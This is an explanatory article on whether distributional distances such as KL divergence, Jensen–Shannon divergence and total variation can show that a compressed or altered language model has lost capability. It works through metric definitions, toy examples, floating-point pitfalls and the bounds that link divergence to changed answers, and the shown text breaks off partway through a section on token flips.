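# Distributional distance as a proxy for capability loss in neural network audits

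## What it means to infer lost ability from changed outputs

A distributional distance measures how far a changed neural network's output probabilities have moved from the original's. Researchers who compress, edit or take apart language models routinely report such distances, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They often treat a large value as evidence that the model has lost some ability and a small value as evidence that it has not, but a loss of ability is only one of the changes that can move the output probabilities.

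The person who draws the inference is in effect an auditor, who alters part of a model, or receives one that someone else has altered, and wants to know what it can no longer do. For example, an engineer might shrink a model to fit on a laptop, or a safety team might try to remove dangerous knowledge and need to find out whether the removal worked. Both compare the altered model with the unmodified original, called the reference model.

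A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some preceding text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, so that they become probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of one current model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as 248,320 tokens. At every position in a text, two models with a vocabulary this size each produce about a quarter of a million probabilities, and a distance reduces the two lists to one number.

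### Ways of changing a model

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text).

Compression is the most common reason to intervene. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) defines quantization as reducing the number of bits that hold each weight, each activation or both. A typical case reduces weights from 16 bits to 4. Pruning removes weights altogether. Cruder related methods delete rows and columns of the weight matrices, or the last few layers of the network.

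Editing changes selected weights to alter one piece of information, such as the city where the model places a landmark, and aims to leave everything else unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, and its effects are hard to confine. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 Instruct model on programming examples, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. Even on this different kind of text, their statistical test detected the fine-tuning more than half the time, including after a single pass over the data at a small learning rate.

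Ablation and activation patching are interpretability methods, used to study how a network produces its outputs. Ablation removes an internal component's contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two simple forms. Zero ablation replaces the component's activations with zeros, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

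Activation patching is more selective than ablation. In one example, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's activations, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations replacing that component's own. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The two prompts share a language and grammar, so the experiment holds those fixed, whereas an ablation could also disrupt the model's handling of them.

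People modify models for purposes that differ as much as their methods. An engineer who quantizes a model hopes that nothing changes, while a researcher who ablates a component often hopes to see a specific change.

### Distance metrics and capability metrics

Inferring lost ability from changed outputs depends on the distinction between capability metrics and distance metrics. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction in a study of compressed models. A capability metric, such as accuracy or perplexity, measures how well a model does a task, without regard to any other model. Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text, and it falls as those probabilities rise. A distance metric measures how far the changed model's outputs are from the reference model's, whether the change is for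 better or worse. Examples are KL divergence and the share of test questions on which the answer flips between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues argue that distances are better than capability metrics for evaluating compressed models, because a compressed model should behave as a drop-in replacement, so even an improvement counts as a departure from the original. The argument is sound for that purpose, but it does not carry over to an auditor who asks what a model has lost, since a newly correct answer is not a loss. Even for compression, Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" that may or may not turn into visible degradation in use.

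Distances still have practical advantages. KL divergence can be computed on any text, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. *SHq* (2026), which presents a quantization method, averages it over about 500,000 tokens of educational web pages. Computing a distance takes one pass of each model over the text. According to Nikolić and colleagues, volunteers and companies have published hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone, and a full set of benchmarks for each would cost a great deal, so people choosing among them fall back on KL divergence or perplexity. Interpretability researchers also use KL divergence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists KL divergence from an undisturbed run among the measures of a patch's effect.

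The single pass relies on teacher forcing, which means scoring both models on the same fixed text. For one of their measurements, Nikolić and colleagues first run the reference model through the text and store its probabilities at each position they intend to score. They then run the quantized model through the same tokens and compare the two models position by position. Both models predict the hundredth token from the same ninety-nine tokens, whatever either would have written on its own. If each model had generated its own text, the texts would have diverged at the first differing token, and every later comparison would have mixed a change in the model with a change in the preceding text. Because the text is fixed, a teacher-forced distance does not show how small errors build up over a long answer that the model generates itself.

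The last attraction of distributional distance is its sensitivity. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so it can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change considerably. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized Teuken-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%. The total variation between the next-token distributions of the original and quantized models was 0.560, meaning that 56% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

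The distance covers the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, whereas the accuracy comes from comparing the likelihoods of complete candidate answers. Much of the probability may have moved among tokens that appear in none of those answers, so the distance does not show that the model was 56% worse in some hidden way. Qamar and colleagues say that their distances do not directly establish correctness. The case shows that accuracy can miss a large change, but not whether the change did any harm.

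### A three-token example

A toy example can completely separate a change in a model's outputs from harm to its ability. Suppose only three tokens are possible at some point in a text. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the first token is correct. Interventions A and B each move 0.10 of probability between the first two tokens, in opposite directions.

| Model | Correct token | Second token | Third token | KL from reference (nats) | Top choice |
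|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | right |
| Change A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | about 0.022 | wrong |
| Change B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | about 0.024 | right |

For change A, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.022. The same sum for change B gives about 0.024. An auditor who assumed that a smaller distance meant a healthier model would pick A, which now gets the answer wrong. Change B gives the better model, because it still answers correctly and now puts more probability on the correct answer.

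The difference between 0.022 and 0.024 is small enough to dismiss as a tie, but a third intervention gives a clearer example. If it moved the probabilities to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the KL divergence would be about 0.32, some fourteen times that of change A, and the answer would still be right. The calculation does not include which token is correct, so refining the arithmetic cannot add that information.

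The proxy often works because real interventions are not designed to produce such cases, and random damage to a trained network tends to hurt more than it helps. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence followed benchmark scores closely among heavily compressed models, but was not useful for ranking models that remained close to the reference. The usefulness of the distance therefore depends on the intervention and on how far the model has moved, and has to be determined empirically.

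### From the intervention to the ability

Between the auditor's change and the conclusion about ability lies a chain:

intervention → shifted distribution → changed answers → changed score → lost capability

A distance metric measures how much a network's outputs have changed. An auditor usually wants to claim that the network has lost an ability, and each step in the inference from changed outputs to lost ability can fail.

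The size of the shift depends on the text the auditor uses to measure it. An intervention that ruined a model's Turkish might barely affect an average over English web pages. Whether a shift changes an answer depends on the margin, which is the gap between the model's first and second choices. In the example, change A overturned a margin of 0.10.

A model's answers can change without changing its score, because questions it newly gets right can offset those it newly gets wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals on public benchmarks. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models differed on which questions they got right.

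The step from score to capability gets too little attention. A single test score may badly understate capability, meaning what a model can do on a kind of task when someone prompts it properly or retrains it lightly. Singh took one unmodified model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, although the outputs were identical. This was a small exploratory check on one model and one task, but the increase was larger than any effect of compression in the same paper.

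Nikolić and colleagues ran into a similar problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their prompt told the Qwen model to output only the letter of its answer, but the model began to reason instead. The scoring software often failed to find a valid letter and marked the response wrong. When the researchers inspected the responses by hand, they found that the model could generally answer correctly. The original, unquantized model behaved the same way, so quantization did not cause the problem. But an intervention could easily cause it by making a model less likely to answer in the expected format, and an auditor who looked only at the score would then report a loss of knowledge that had not occurred.

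### Three audit questions

Much of the confusion about distances comes from treating three different questions as one: whether this is the same model, whether it is worse at a given task, and whether it has lost an ability.

Distributional distances work best for testing whether two models are the same. Gao and colleagues used them to audit companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models over the internet, where customers cannot inspect the weights. They sampled completions from 31 such services and from the published weights, then tested whether the two sets of text could plausibly come from the same distribution. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test needed no answer key, and for this question it did not matter whether the differences were improvements.

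They also checked how well their distance matched differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of automatically graded programming tasks. The relationship was moderate, with the distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Some of the mismatch came from pairs in which both versions did very badly. In one pair, the first version wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense, so the distance between them was large even though they were about equally bad at the tasks.

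Labelled tests are the way to determine whether a model is worse at a task, preferably tests that compare the two models question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a form of McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both models get right or both get wrong and checks whether losses outnumber gains among the rest by more than chance would explain. A nonsignificant result does not show that the models are equally good because, as Singh points out, a small enough test will detect nothing.

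The answers to these first two questions can differ for the same model. Helcig and colleagues call a quantized model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation caused by random sampling, which is around 1% between runs of an unmodified model. They call it distribution-lossless if its next-token distribution is practically indistinguishable from the original's. With their method, some models met the task standard at as few as 3.3 bits per weight, while the distributional standard required 5 to 6. A model that meets only the task standard is measurably different from the original but performs no worse on those benchmarks.

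Whether an ability is gone is the hardest of the three questions, and neither a distance nor one low score can settle it. Besides the trouble with answer formats, networks can compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. When researchers ablate one of the attention heads that supplies the name, other heads that normally contribute little take over part of the work. In one study of this self-repair, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so much of the ability remained without the component. An auditor can claim that the ability itself is gone only after trying and failing to recover it with better prompts and some retraining, and more thorough attempts make the claim stronger.

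## How the distance is computed

Every distance in common use compares two probabilities for each token i at a given position in a text, p(i) from the reference model and q(i) from the changed model. The formulas combine these probabilities in different ways, so a change that is large under one formula can be small under another. The reported number also depends on which positions the researcher scores, how they average over them and how much of the vocabulary they keep.

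### The formulas

Forward KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the reference model's probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln [p(i) / q(i)]

A token adds a lot to this sum when the reference model gives it a high probability and the changed model gives it almost none. The ratio p(i)/q(i) grows without limit as q(i) approaches zero, so forward KL has no maximum. Reverse KL swaps the two models, giving Σ q(i) ln [q(i) / p(i)], and becomes large when the changed model gives high probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, and uses forward KL to measure how far compression disturbs the original model's choices. An auditor looking for lost abilities has the same reason to prefer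 it. Someone looking for newly acquired behaviour should probably report reverse KL as well.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Because m(i) is always at least half of p(i) and half of q(i), neither ratio can exceed two, so a token with almost no probability in one distribution cannot dominate the result. JS divergence is also symmetric. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693) in nats, which use natural logarithms, and 1 in base-2 logarithms. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses nats. *AdaSD* (2025), which presents a method for faster text generation, uses base 2 and also takes the square root, which it calls the Jensen–Shannon distance. To interpret "JS = 0.1", a reader therefore needs to know the base of the logarithm and whether the value is a square root.

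Total variation is ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|. It counts how much probability has moved and pays no attention to whether it came from a common token or a rare one. Hellinger distance applies a similar comparison to square roots:

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ [√p(i) − √q(i)]² )

Like total variation, Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1, but it compares the square roots of the probabilities, which makes it more sensitive when a rare token loses most of its probability.

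Helcig and colleagues propose judging quantized models by the expected acceptance rate, which is the probability mass that the two distributions have in common, averaged over positions. At each position it equals Σ min(p(i), q(i)), or one minus the total variation distance. The name comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens and a slower one accepts or rejects them. The rate is also how often one token drawn from each model would match if the two draws were linked to agree as often as the probabilities permit. Separate runs of the models can agree much less often. Two identical models with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 have an acceptance rate of 1, but independent draws from them agree only 42% of the time.

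Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. One minus this share is the rate of token flips. Top-1 agreement ignores all lower-ranked tokens.

The three-token reference model from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, shows how much these measures can differ. Change C moves 0.09 of probability from the first token to the second, and Change D moves 0.09 from the third token to the first.

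| Measure | Change C (0.41, 0.49, 0.10) | Change D (0.59, 0.40, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Expected acceptance rate | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.018 | 0.148 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.018 | 0.075 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.0045 | 0.023 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.067 | 0.159 |
| Most probable token | changed | unchanged |

Total variation is the same for changes C and D. Forward KL is eight times as large for D as for C, because the third token loses nine tenths of its probability in D. Only top-1 agreement ranks C as more serious, because only C changes the output of a model that always chooses its most probable token. Which change matters more depends on how the model is used. If the model samples its output, D reduces the third token's frequency from one draw in ten to one in a hundred, which could be the loss an auditor is looking for.

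### Why a perplexity difference is a weaker measure

Researchers often report a change in perplexity alongside or instead of a KL divergence. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually occur, so a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. If the reference model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and the changed model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both models have a perplexity of 2.5. KL divergences at different positions cannot cancel in this way, because the exact value at each position is zero or more.

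Dutta and colleagues argue that something like this happens in quantized models. They plotted the change in log-probability for each token of the WikiText-2 corpus under four quantization schemes, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around the original values. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the average log-probability and the perplexity unchanged, but the model's generated text would get worse as the noise grew. Dutta and colleagues call the noise model a good analogy but leave open whether it accurately describes compression.

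The cancellation also depends on the text. If the text were sampled from the reference model, the average fall in log-probability would estimate the forward KL, which is above zero whenever the models differ. The average fall is not guaranteed to be above zero on human-written text, but a language model trained on similar text may closely approximate its distribution, which may be why perplexity often does well in practice. Nikolić and colleagues tested both measures on 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across these widely spread sets of models, the mean change in log-perplexity tracked benchmark scores almost as well as mean KL did. Its rank correlations with the scores were −0.68 for Qwen and −0.87 for Devstral, compared with −0.72 and −0.86 for mean KL.

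An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (Khanal and Capone, 2024), went further and proposed JS divergence as a better metric than perplexity. Khanal and Capone pruned LLaMA-2-7B and tested it on 5,000 instructions. When a method called SparseGPT removed half of the weights, perplexity rose by only 1.4%, while the share of responses that exactly matched the expected text fell by 65%. They preferred JS divergence because it rose steadily with pruning while perplexity stayed nearly flat. GPT-4's ratings of the responses also declined as JS divergence rose.

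Their results are stronger evidence against perplexity than for JS divergence as its replacement. The original model matched the expected text on only 2.4% of the instructions, and the 65% fall reduced this to 0.8%, although a more lenient word-overlap score also fell by 34%. Up to 50% pruning, SparseGPT produced a larger JS divergence from the original model than a rival method, Wanda, yet at 50% it scored better on all three task measures. When Khanal and Capone used instruction data to guide SparseGPT's pruning, the exact-match rate rose to 3.2%, above the original model's, with a JS divergence of 0.079. They acknowledged that a divergence may reflect an improvement, and described their results beyond 50% pruning as inconclusive. They did not compare JS divergence with forward KL, so their study does not show whether symmetry and a fixed maximum bring any advantage.

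### Which positions to score

Researchers compute a distance at each position but usually report one number per model. They have at least three conventions for turning the per-position distances into that number.

The most common method is to average the KL divergence over every position in plain text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. Nikolić and colleagues also describe a response-only version for models that follow instructions. They run both models over a prompt followed by a response, which the reference model generates by default. They then average over the predictions of response tokens alone, so the prompt serves only as context. The two averages can differ greatly. If 900 prompt tokens have a KL divergence of 0.01 each and 100 response tokens have a KL divergence of 0.10 each, the average over the whole text is 0.019 and the response-only average is 0.10.

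Dutta and colleagues score the tokens of multiple-choice answers. They average the scores within each answer option, then over the options for each question, then over all questions. Wrong options therefore count as much as right ones, and a token in a short option counts more than a token in a long one.

Qamar and colleagues measured total variation and JS divergence at a single position per question, immediately after the prompt, in 120 runs covering five models, four benchmarks and six levels of precision. They chose these measures over KL because both have a maximum and treat the models symmetrically, whereas mismatches on very improbable tokens can dominate KL. Both distances generally rose as quantization became more aggressive, while accuracy moved up and down irregularly. The distances also separated two 4-bit formats that accuracy did not distinguish, a uniform one that uses the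 same precision throughout the network and a mixed one that keeps more bits for sensitive parts. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.1% with the uniform format and 32.2% with the mixed one, but the total variation from the original model was 0.221 and 0.055 respectively.

In the same data, the distance sometimes increased without any measured loss of capability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "true" to every question at every precision, including the original. Accuracy therefore stayed at 62.2%, while total variation reached 0.27 and 0.28 at 2 bits. The distance correctly reflected a change, but neither model had shown any ability on this task that quantization could remove.

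Comparisons between models are also unreliable. With the uniform 4-bit format on MMLU, Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.541 and changed 4.6% of its answers between right and wrong, while Mistral-7B had a total variation of only 0.030 and changed 6.1%. This may be partly because the distance and the benchmark score depend on different tokens.

### Mean, median or tail

Divergence is usually uneven across a text. In a worked arithmetic solution, most tokens are almost certain given what precedes them, and a few account for most of the difference between two models. Those few strongly affect the mean but not the median, which would be close to zero for any intervention that left more than half of the positions unchanged. A high percentile such as the 99th reflects only the worst-affected positions.

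For quantization, the choice of summary statistic seems to matter little. Nikolić and colleagues computed the mean, median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of KL over the same text. The rank correlations of these four statistics with benchmark scores were between −0.69 and −0.75 on the Qwen models, and all were −0.86 on Devstral. Quantization disturbs the whole network, so it probably raises all four statistics together. Editing a single fact may not raise them all, so they may not agree as well for other interventions.

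Averaging causes a subtler problem when people compare KL values from different texts, because mean KL is an average of squared effects when disturbances are small. In that range, KL and JS divergence grow with the square of the disturbance, while total variation and Hellinger distance grow in proportion to it. For example, halving a small shift in the model's raw scores halves total variation but divides KL by about four.

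Suppose ten positions in one text each have a KL of 0.01, while in another text one position has 0.10 and the other nine have zero. Both texts have a mean KL of 0.01, but the average of the square roots, which behaves much like total variation, is 0.10 for the first and about 0.03 for the second. Felicio measures this unevenness by dividing the average root by the root of the average. The ratio is 1 when every token diverges equally. It was 0.38 on school mathematics problems and 0.75 on ordinary prose, so the same mean KL corresponded to different amounts of distributional change and different numbers of token flips. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the square root at each position before averaging, or by reporting total variation.

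### Full vocabulary or top-k

For the Qwen model, Nikolić and colleagues put the complete distribution at one position at about 485 kilobytes, while a record of only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes. Over a million positions, that is roughly 500 gigabytes compared with half a gigabyte. They also argue that text generation usually samples from the few most likely tokens, so agreement on the rest has little effect on the generated text.

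The simplest form of truncation sums the KL formula over the reference model's top k tokens and drops the rest. The result is not a proper divergence, because it can be negative. If those tokens hold 0.90 of the probability in the reference model and 0.95 in the changed one, in the same proportions, the sum is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.05. Including the omitted tokens would make the total positive.

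Nikolić and colleagues instead rescale each model's own top k probabilities to add up to one, then sum over the reference model's list. If a token on that list is missing from the changed model's top k, the changed model's rescaled distribution gives it zero probability, which would make the KL infinite. In that case, they substitute a log-probability of −10, a probability of about 0.000045.

The substitute keeps the result finite, but it introduces a jump when a token falls off the list. Suppose k is 20, and the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.02, while the changed model gives it 0.005 and ranks it twenty-first. Ignoring the small effect of rescaling, the token's true contribution is 0.02 ln 4, or 0.028. With the substitute it is 0.12, more than four times as much, although the token missed the list by one place. If the changed model's true probability were below 0.000045,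 the substitute would understate the contribution. The size of the penalty is a convention, so reports that use different values of k or different floors are not strictly comparable.

Felicio keeps the reference model's top 64 tokens and combines all the others into one extra category, so both distributions still add up to one and no token needs an invented probability. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens never increases total variation or JS divergence, so grouping can hide differences within the tail but cannot create them. In Felicio's data, the full-vocabulary values were only slightly larger, by a median factor of 1.003 for KL and 1.001 for total variation, although the shortfall for total variation reached 7% at the 95th percentile. For an audit that cannot store full distributions, this looks like the safest of the three methods.

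The acceptance rate needs no floor, because the smaller of two probabilities approaches zero when one model assigns a token almost no probability. Helcig and colleagues sum it over the reference model's top 10 tokens, reasoning that the remaining probability is negligible. That holds when the model is confident, but when many continuations are plausible, two identical models would score below 1 unless the researcher rescaled the ten probabilities.

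### Rounding errors between near-identical models

Even an untruncated KL, which mathematically cannot be negative, can come out negative on a computer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, trace the problem to how PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, evaluates the formula. Users have reported negative values since 2019, and the usual advice has been to replace them with zero, but this does not correct the positive values, many of which are also wrong.

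When two distributions are very close, rounding errors can be as large as the KL divergence itself, because the terms of the KL sum nearly cancel. Let p be 0.5 and 0.5, and let q be 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms are about −0.00009999 and +0.00010001, and their sum is about 0.00000002. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.00000006, which is harmless for either logarithm alone but not for a sum thousands of times smaller than its terms. More generally, when two models differ by a small relative amount δ, the KL is of the order of δ², while the usual formula adds positive and negative terms of the order of δ or larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, this problem begins at much larger divergences.

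Some of the error arises before the library evaluates the KL formula. Software usually converts each model's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities and rounds them, and the rounding destroys the small differences that the KL should measure. When Yang and colleagues corrected PyTorch's loss function but kept the rounded 16-bit probabilities, at least 96.8% of tokens in their two 8-bit test models still had errors of 1% or more. Converting saved probabilities to a more precise format cannot recover the lost digits.

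Yang and colleagues compared those two test models, both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the original over 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2. PyTorch's loss function understated the mean KL by 19.0% for one model and 4.4% for the other, and gave negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With the library's built-in averaging option, it returned exactly zero for both, so an engineer relying on that option would have concluded that 8-bit quantization changed nothing.

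Calculating KL in 16 bits can also misrank layers. Engineers often quantize one layer at a time, measure the resulting KL and keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. At 8 bits, the true KL for the model's 28 layers ranged from 0.000036 to 0.00026. The 16-bit calculation gave negative values for 24 layers and reversed the order of 19 of the 378 possible pairs. Even so, the most common configuration selected the right layers to protect. The worst case Yang and colleagues report used a different 16-bit format and a different KL function. It chose four wrong layers out of the eight it protected and raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%.

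Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they search for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism for one task. A common method ablates each connection, or edge, and scores it by the KL divergence between the normal and altered outputs. Most edges matter very little, so most scores are tiny. Yang and colleagues checked the scores from an existing circuit-finding library on GPT-2 models and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

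| Task and model | Wrong edge scores, 32-bit |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | 19% |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 small | 46% |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 medium | 59% |

These errors had little effect on the circuits. In all three cases, the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same as with exact arithmetic, because the errors were confined to scores below about 0.000001. They matter when a researcher sets a very low threshold or makes claims about edges of little effect. With 16-bit arithmetic, errors also affected the top of the ranking, and on GPT-2 medium only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were correct.

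The repair works from the logits and never forms the KL out of rounded probabilities. It first subtracts one model's logits from the other's, token by token, which preserves small differences. It then removes any shift common to all tokens, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result for each token is w(i) = ln [p(i) / q(i)], and the divergence becomes

KL(p‖q) = Σ q(i) [w(i) e^w(i) − e^w(i) + 1]

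This equals the usual formula, because q(i) e^w(i) is p(i) and both sets of probabilities sum to one. The expression in brackets is never negative, so the terms cannot cancel. For very small w(i), the software evaluates the bracket with a series that begins w(i)²/2. In the example with 0.5001 and 0.4999, the two terms are each about 0.00000001, and their sum is correct. In the tests on quantized Qwen models, this method matched a 64-bit calculation at every token, ranked all 28 layers correctly, and left no wrong 32-bit circuit scores.

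The repair makes the KL accurate for the logits it receives, but those logits may be coarse. Felicio notes that logits in bf16, a common 16-bit format, can only take values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. As a result, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and ties accounted for most of the token flips under the smallest disturbances. Computing the network's final layer in 32 bits removes most of these ties.

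Differences in execution also set a floor on the measured distance. Yang and colleagues ran one unmodified model twice, once processing the text in a single pass and once token by token with stored intermediate results. In bf16, the true KL between the two runs was about 0.0011. An auditor can find this floor by comparing the reference model with itself under the audit's conditions, and should not attribute a distance of that size to the intervention.

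## How a shift in probabilities becomes changed answers

When a model samples its answers, a small change in its probabilities can change its expected score only slightly. This guarantee weakens as answers get longer, and it does not cover a model that always outputs its most probable token. For such a model, the number of changed answers depends largely on how often the top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities before the intervention.

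### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The expected score of the changed model then differs from the reference model's by at most the total variation between their distributions over answers. An auditor who has only a KL divergence can use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses this inequality to bound how much the average of any bounded quantity can change. For one-token answers, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats means the total variation distance is at most 0.10, so a model that averaged 70% before the intervention must average between 60% and 80% after it.

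The true change may be close to this ceiling or far below it. For change A in the three-token example, the KL of 0.022 gives a ceiling of 0.106, barely above the true total variation of 0.10. For change D, which nearly eliminated the third token, the KL of 0.148 gives a ceiling of 0.27, three times the true value of 0.09. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Pinsker's inequality as tight when two distributions differ uniformly across the vocabulary and loose when a few tokens account for most of the divergence. In Felicio's compressed models, the average total variation per token was about two thirds of the ceiling.

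The guarantee assumes that the model samples its tokens. Many benchmark runs use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. Under change A, a sampling model's chance of giving the right answer falls from 50% to 40%, while a greedy model goes from always right to always wrong. If the top two tokens had started closer in probability, a far smaller shift would have changed the greedy model's answer.

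However, a large distance does not imply any capability loss. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" with probability 0.98 and the changed model answers "yes" with probability 0.98. The total variation distance is close to 1, but a grader that ignores capitalization gives both models the same score.

KL can be large even when total variation is small. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) note in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* that no general inequality bounds KL from above in terms of total variation. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 10⁻³⁰ and the other tokens share the difference, the KL is about 0.63 nats. Pinsker's inequality would allow a total variation of 0.56, but the actual total variation is 0.01. No expected score can therefore change by more than one percentage point.

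### How the guarantee fades with length

Most answers are longer than one token, and KL adds up across tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of their token-level KLs, on text sampled from the first model. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore becomes 2 nats over a 200-token answer. At 2 nats, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation is 1, which is the maximum possible value, so the bound is uninformative.

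The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a ceiling that never quite reaches 1:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(p‖q)) )

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends this inequality from 2 nats upwards, where Pinsker's is useless. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's gives the lower ceiling up to about 1.594 nats, or 159 tokens at 0.01 nats each.

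| Answer length at 0.01 nats per token | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker ceiling | Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 200 tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 500 tokens | 5 | above 1 | 0.997 |

A ceiling of 0.93 is hardly more useful than a ceiling of 1, since a model that scored 95% could still fall to 2%.

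Some measurements lose their guarantee even sooner. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) considers quantities that depend on two responses from the same model, such as how often they match exactly. These quantities can change by at most the square root of the total KL, without the division by two, so the limit reaches 1 at one nat, or 100 tokens in this example.

Adding up total variation has the same problem. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that the total variation between whole texts is at most the expected sum of the token-level values. This bound grows in proportion to length, while the bound from Pinsker's inequality grows with the square root of length. At a total variation of 0.05 per token, the sum reaches 1 after only 20 tokens. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's bound for the same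 length is 0.32.

The guarantee weakens as answers get longer, but not as the number of questions grows. On a test with 200 one-token questions and a mean KL of 0.01 at the answer positions, the average expected score can change by at most 0.07, the same limit as for a single question. An auditor also cannot multiply an average KL measured on Wikipedia by the length of an answer, because the addition rule applies to text sampled from the reference model.

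### Close calls and the square root of KL

Under greedy decoding, an output changes only when the intervention makes a different token the most probable at some position. Felicio proves that this requires a total variation at that position of at least half the margin, which is the original gap in probability between the top two tokens. The probability lost by the old first choice and the probability gained by the new one must together cover the margin, and neither change can be larger than the total variation. If the margin is 0.10, a shift with a total variation below 0.05 therefore cannot change the most probable token.

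This limits how often tokens can flip under greedy decoding. For any threshold h, the share of positions with token flips is at most the share with margins below h, plus twice the mean total variation divided by h. For example, if 5% of positions have margins below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of tokens can flip. The margin rule held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked, but the limit was loose. Compressed models typically had about 16% of the flips it allowed.

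The actual number of flips depends more directly on how an intervention disturbs the margins, measured here as differences between logits. Suppose a small intervention shifts every logit by an amount on the order of ε. The margins also shift by about ε, so flips occur only at positions that were already within about ε of a tie. Doubling ε roughly doubles the number of such positions, and so the number of flips. For small ε, KL grows with ε², so the flip rate grows with the square root of KL.

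Felicio's estimate for small disturbances is

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the shift in the margin)

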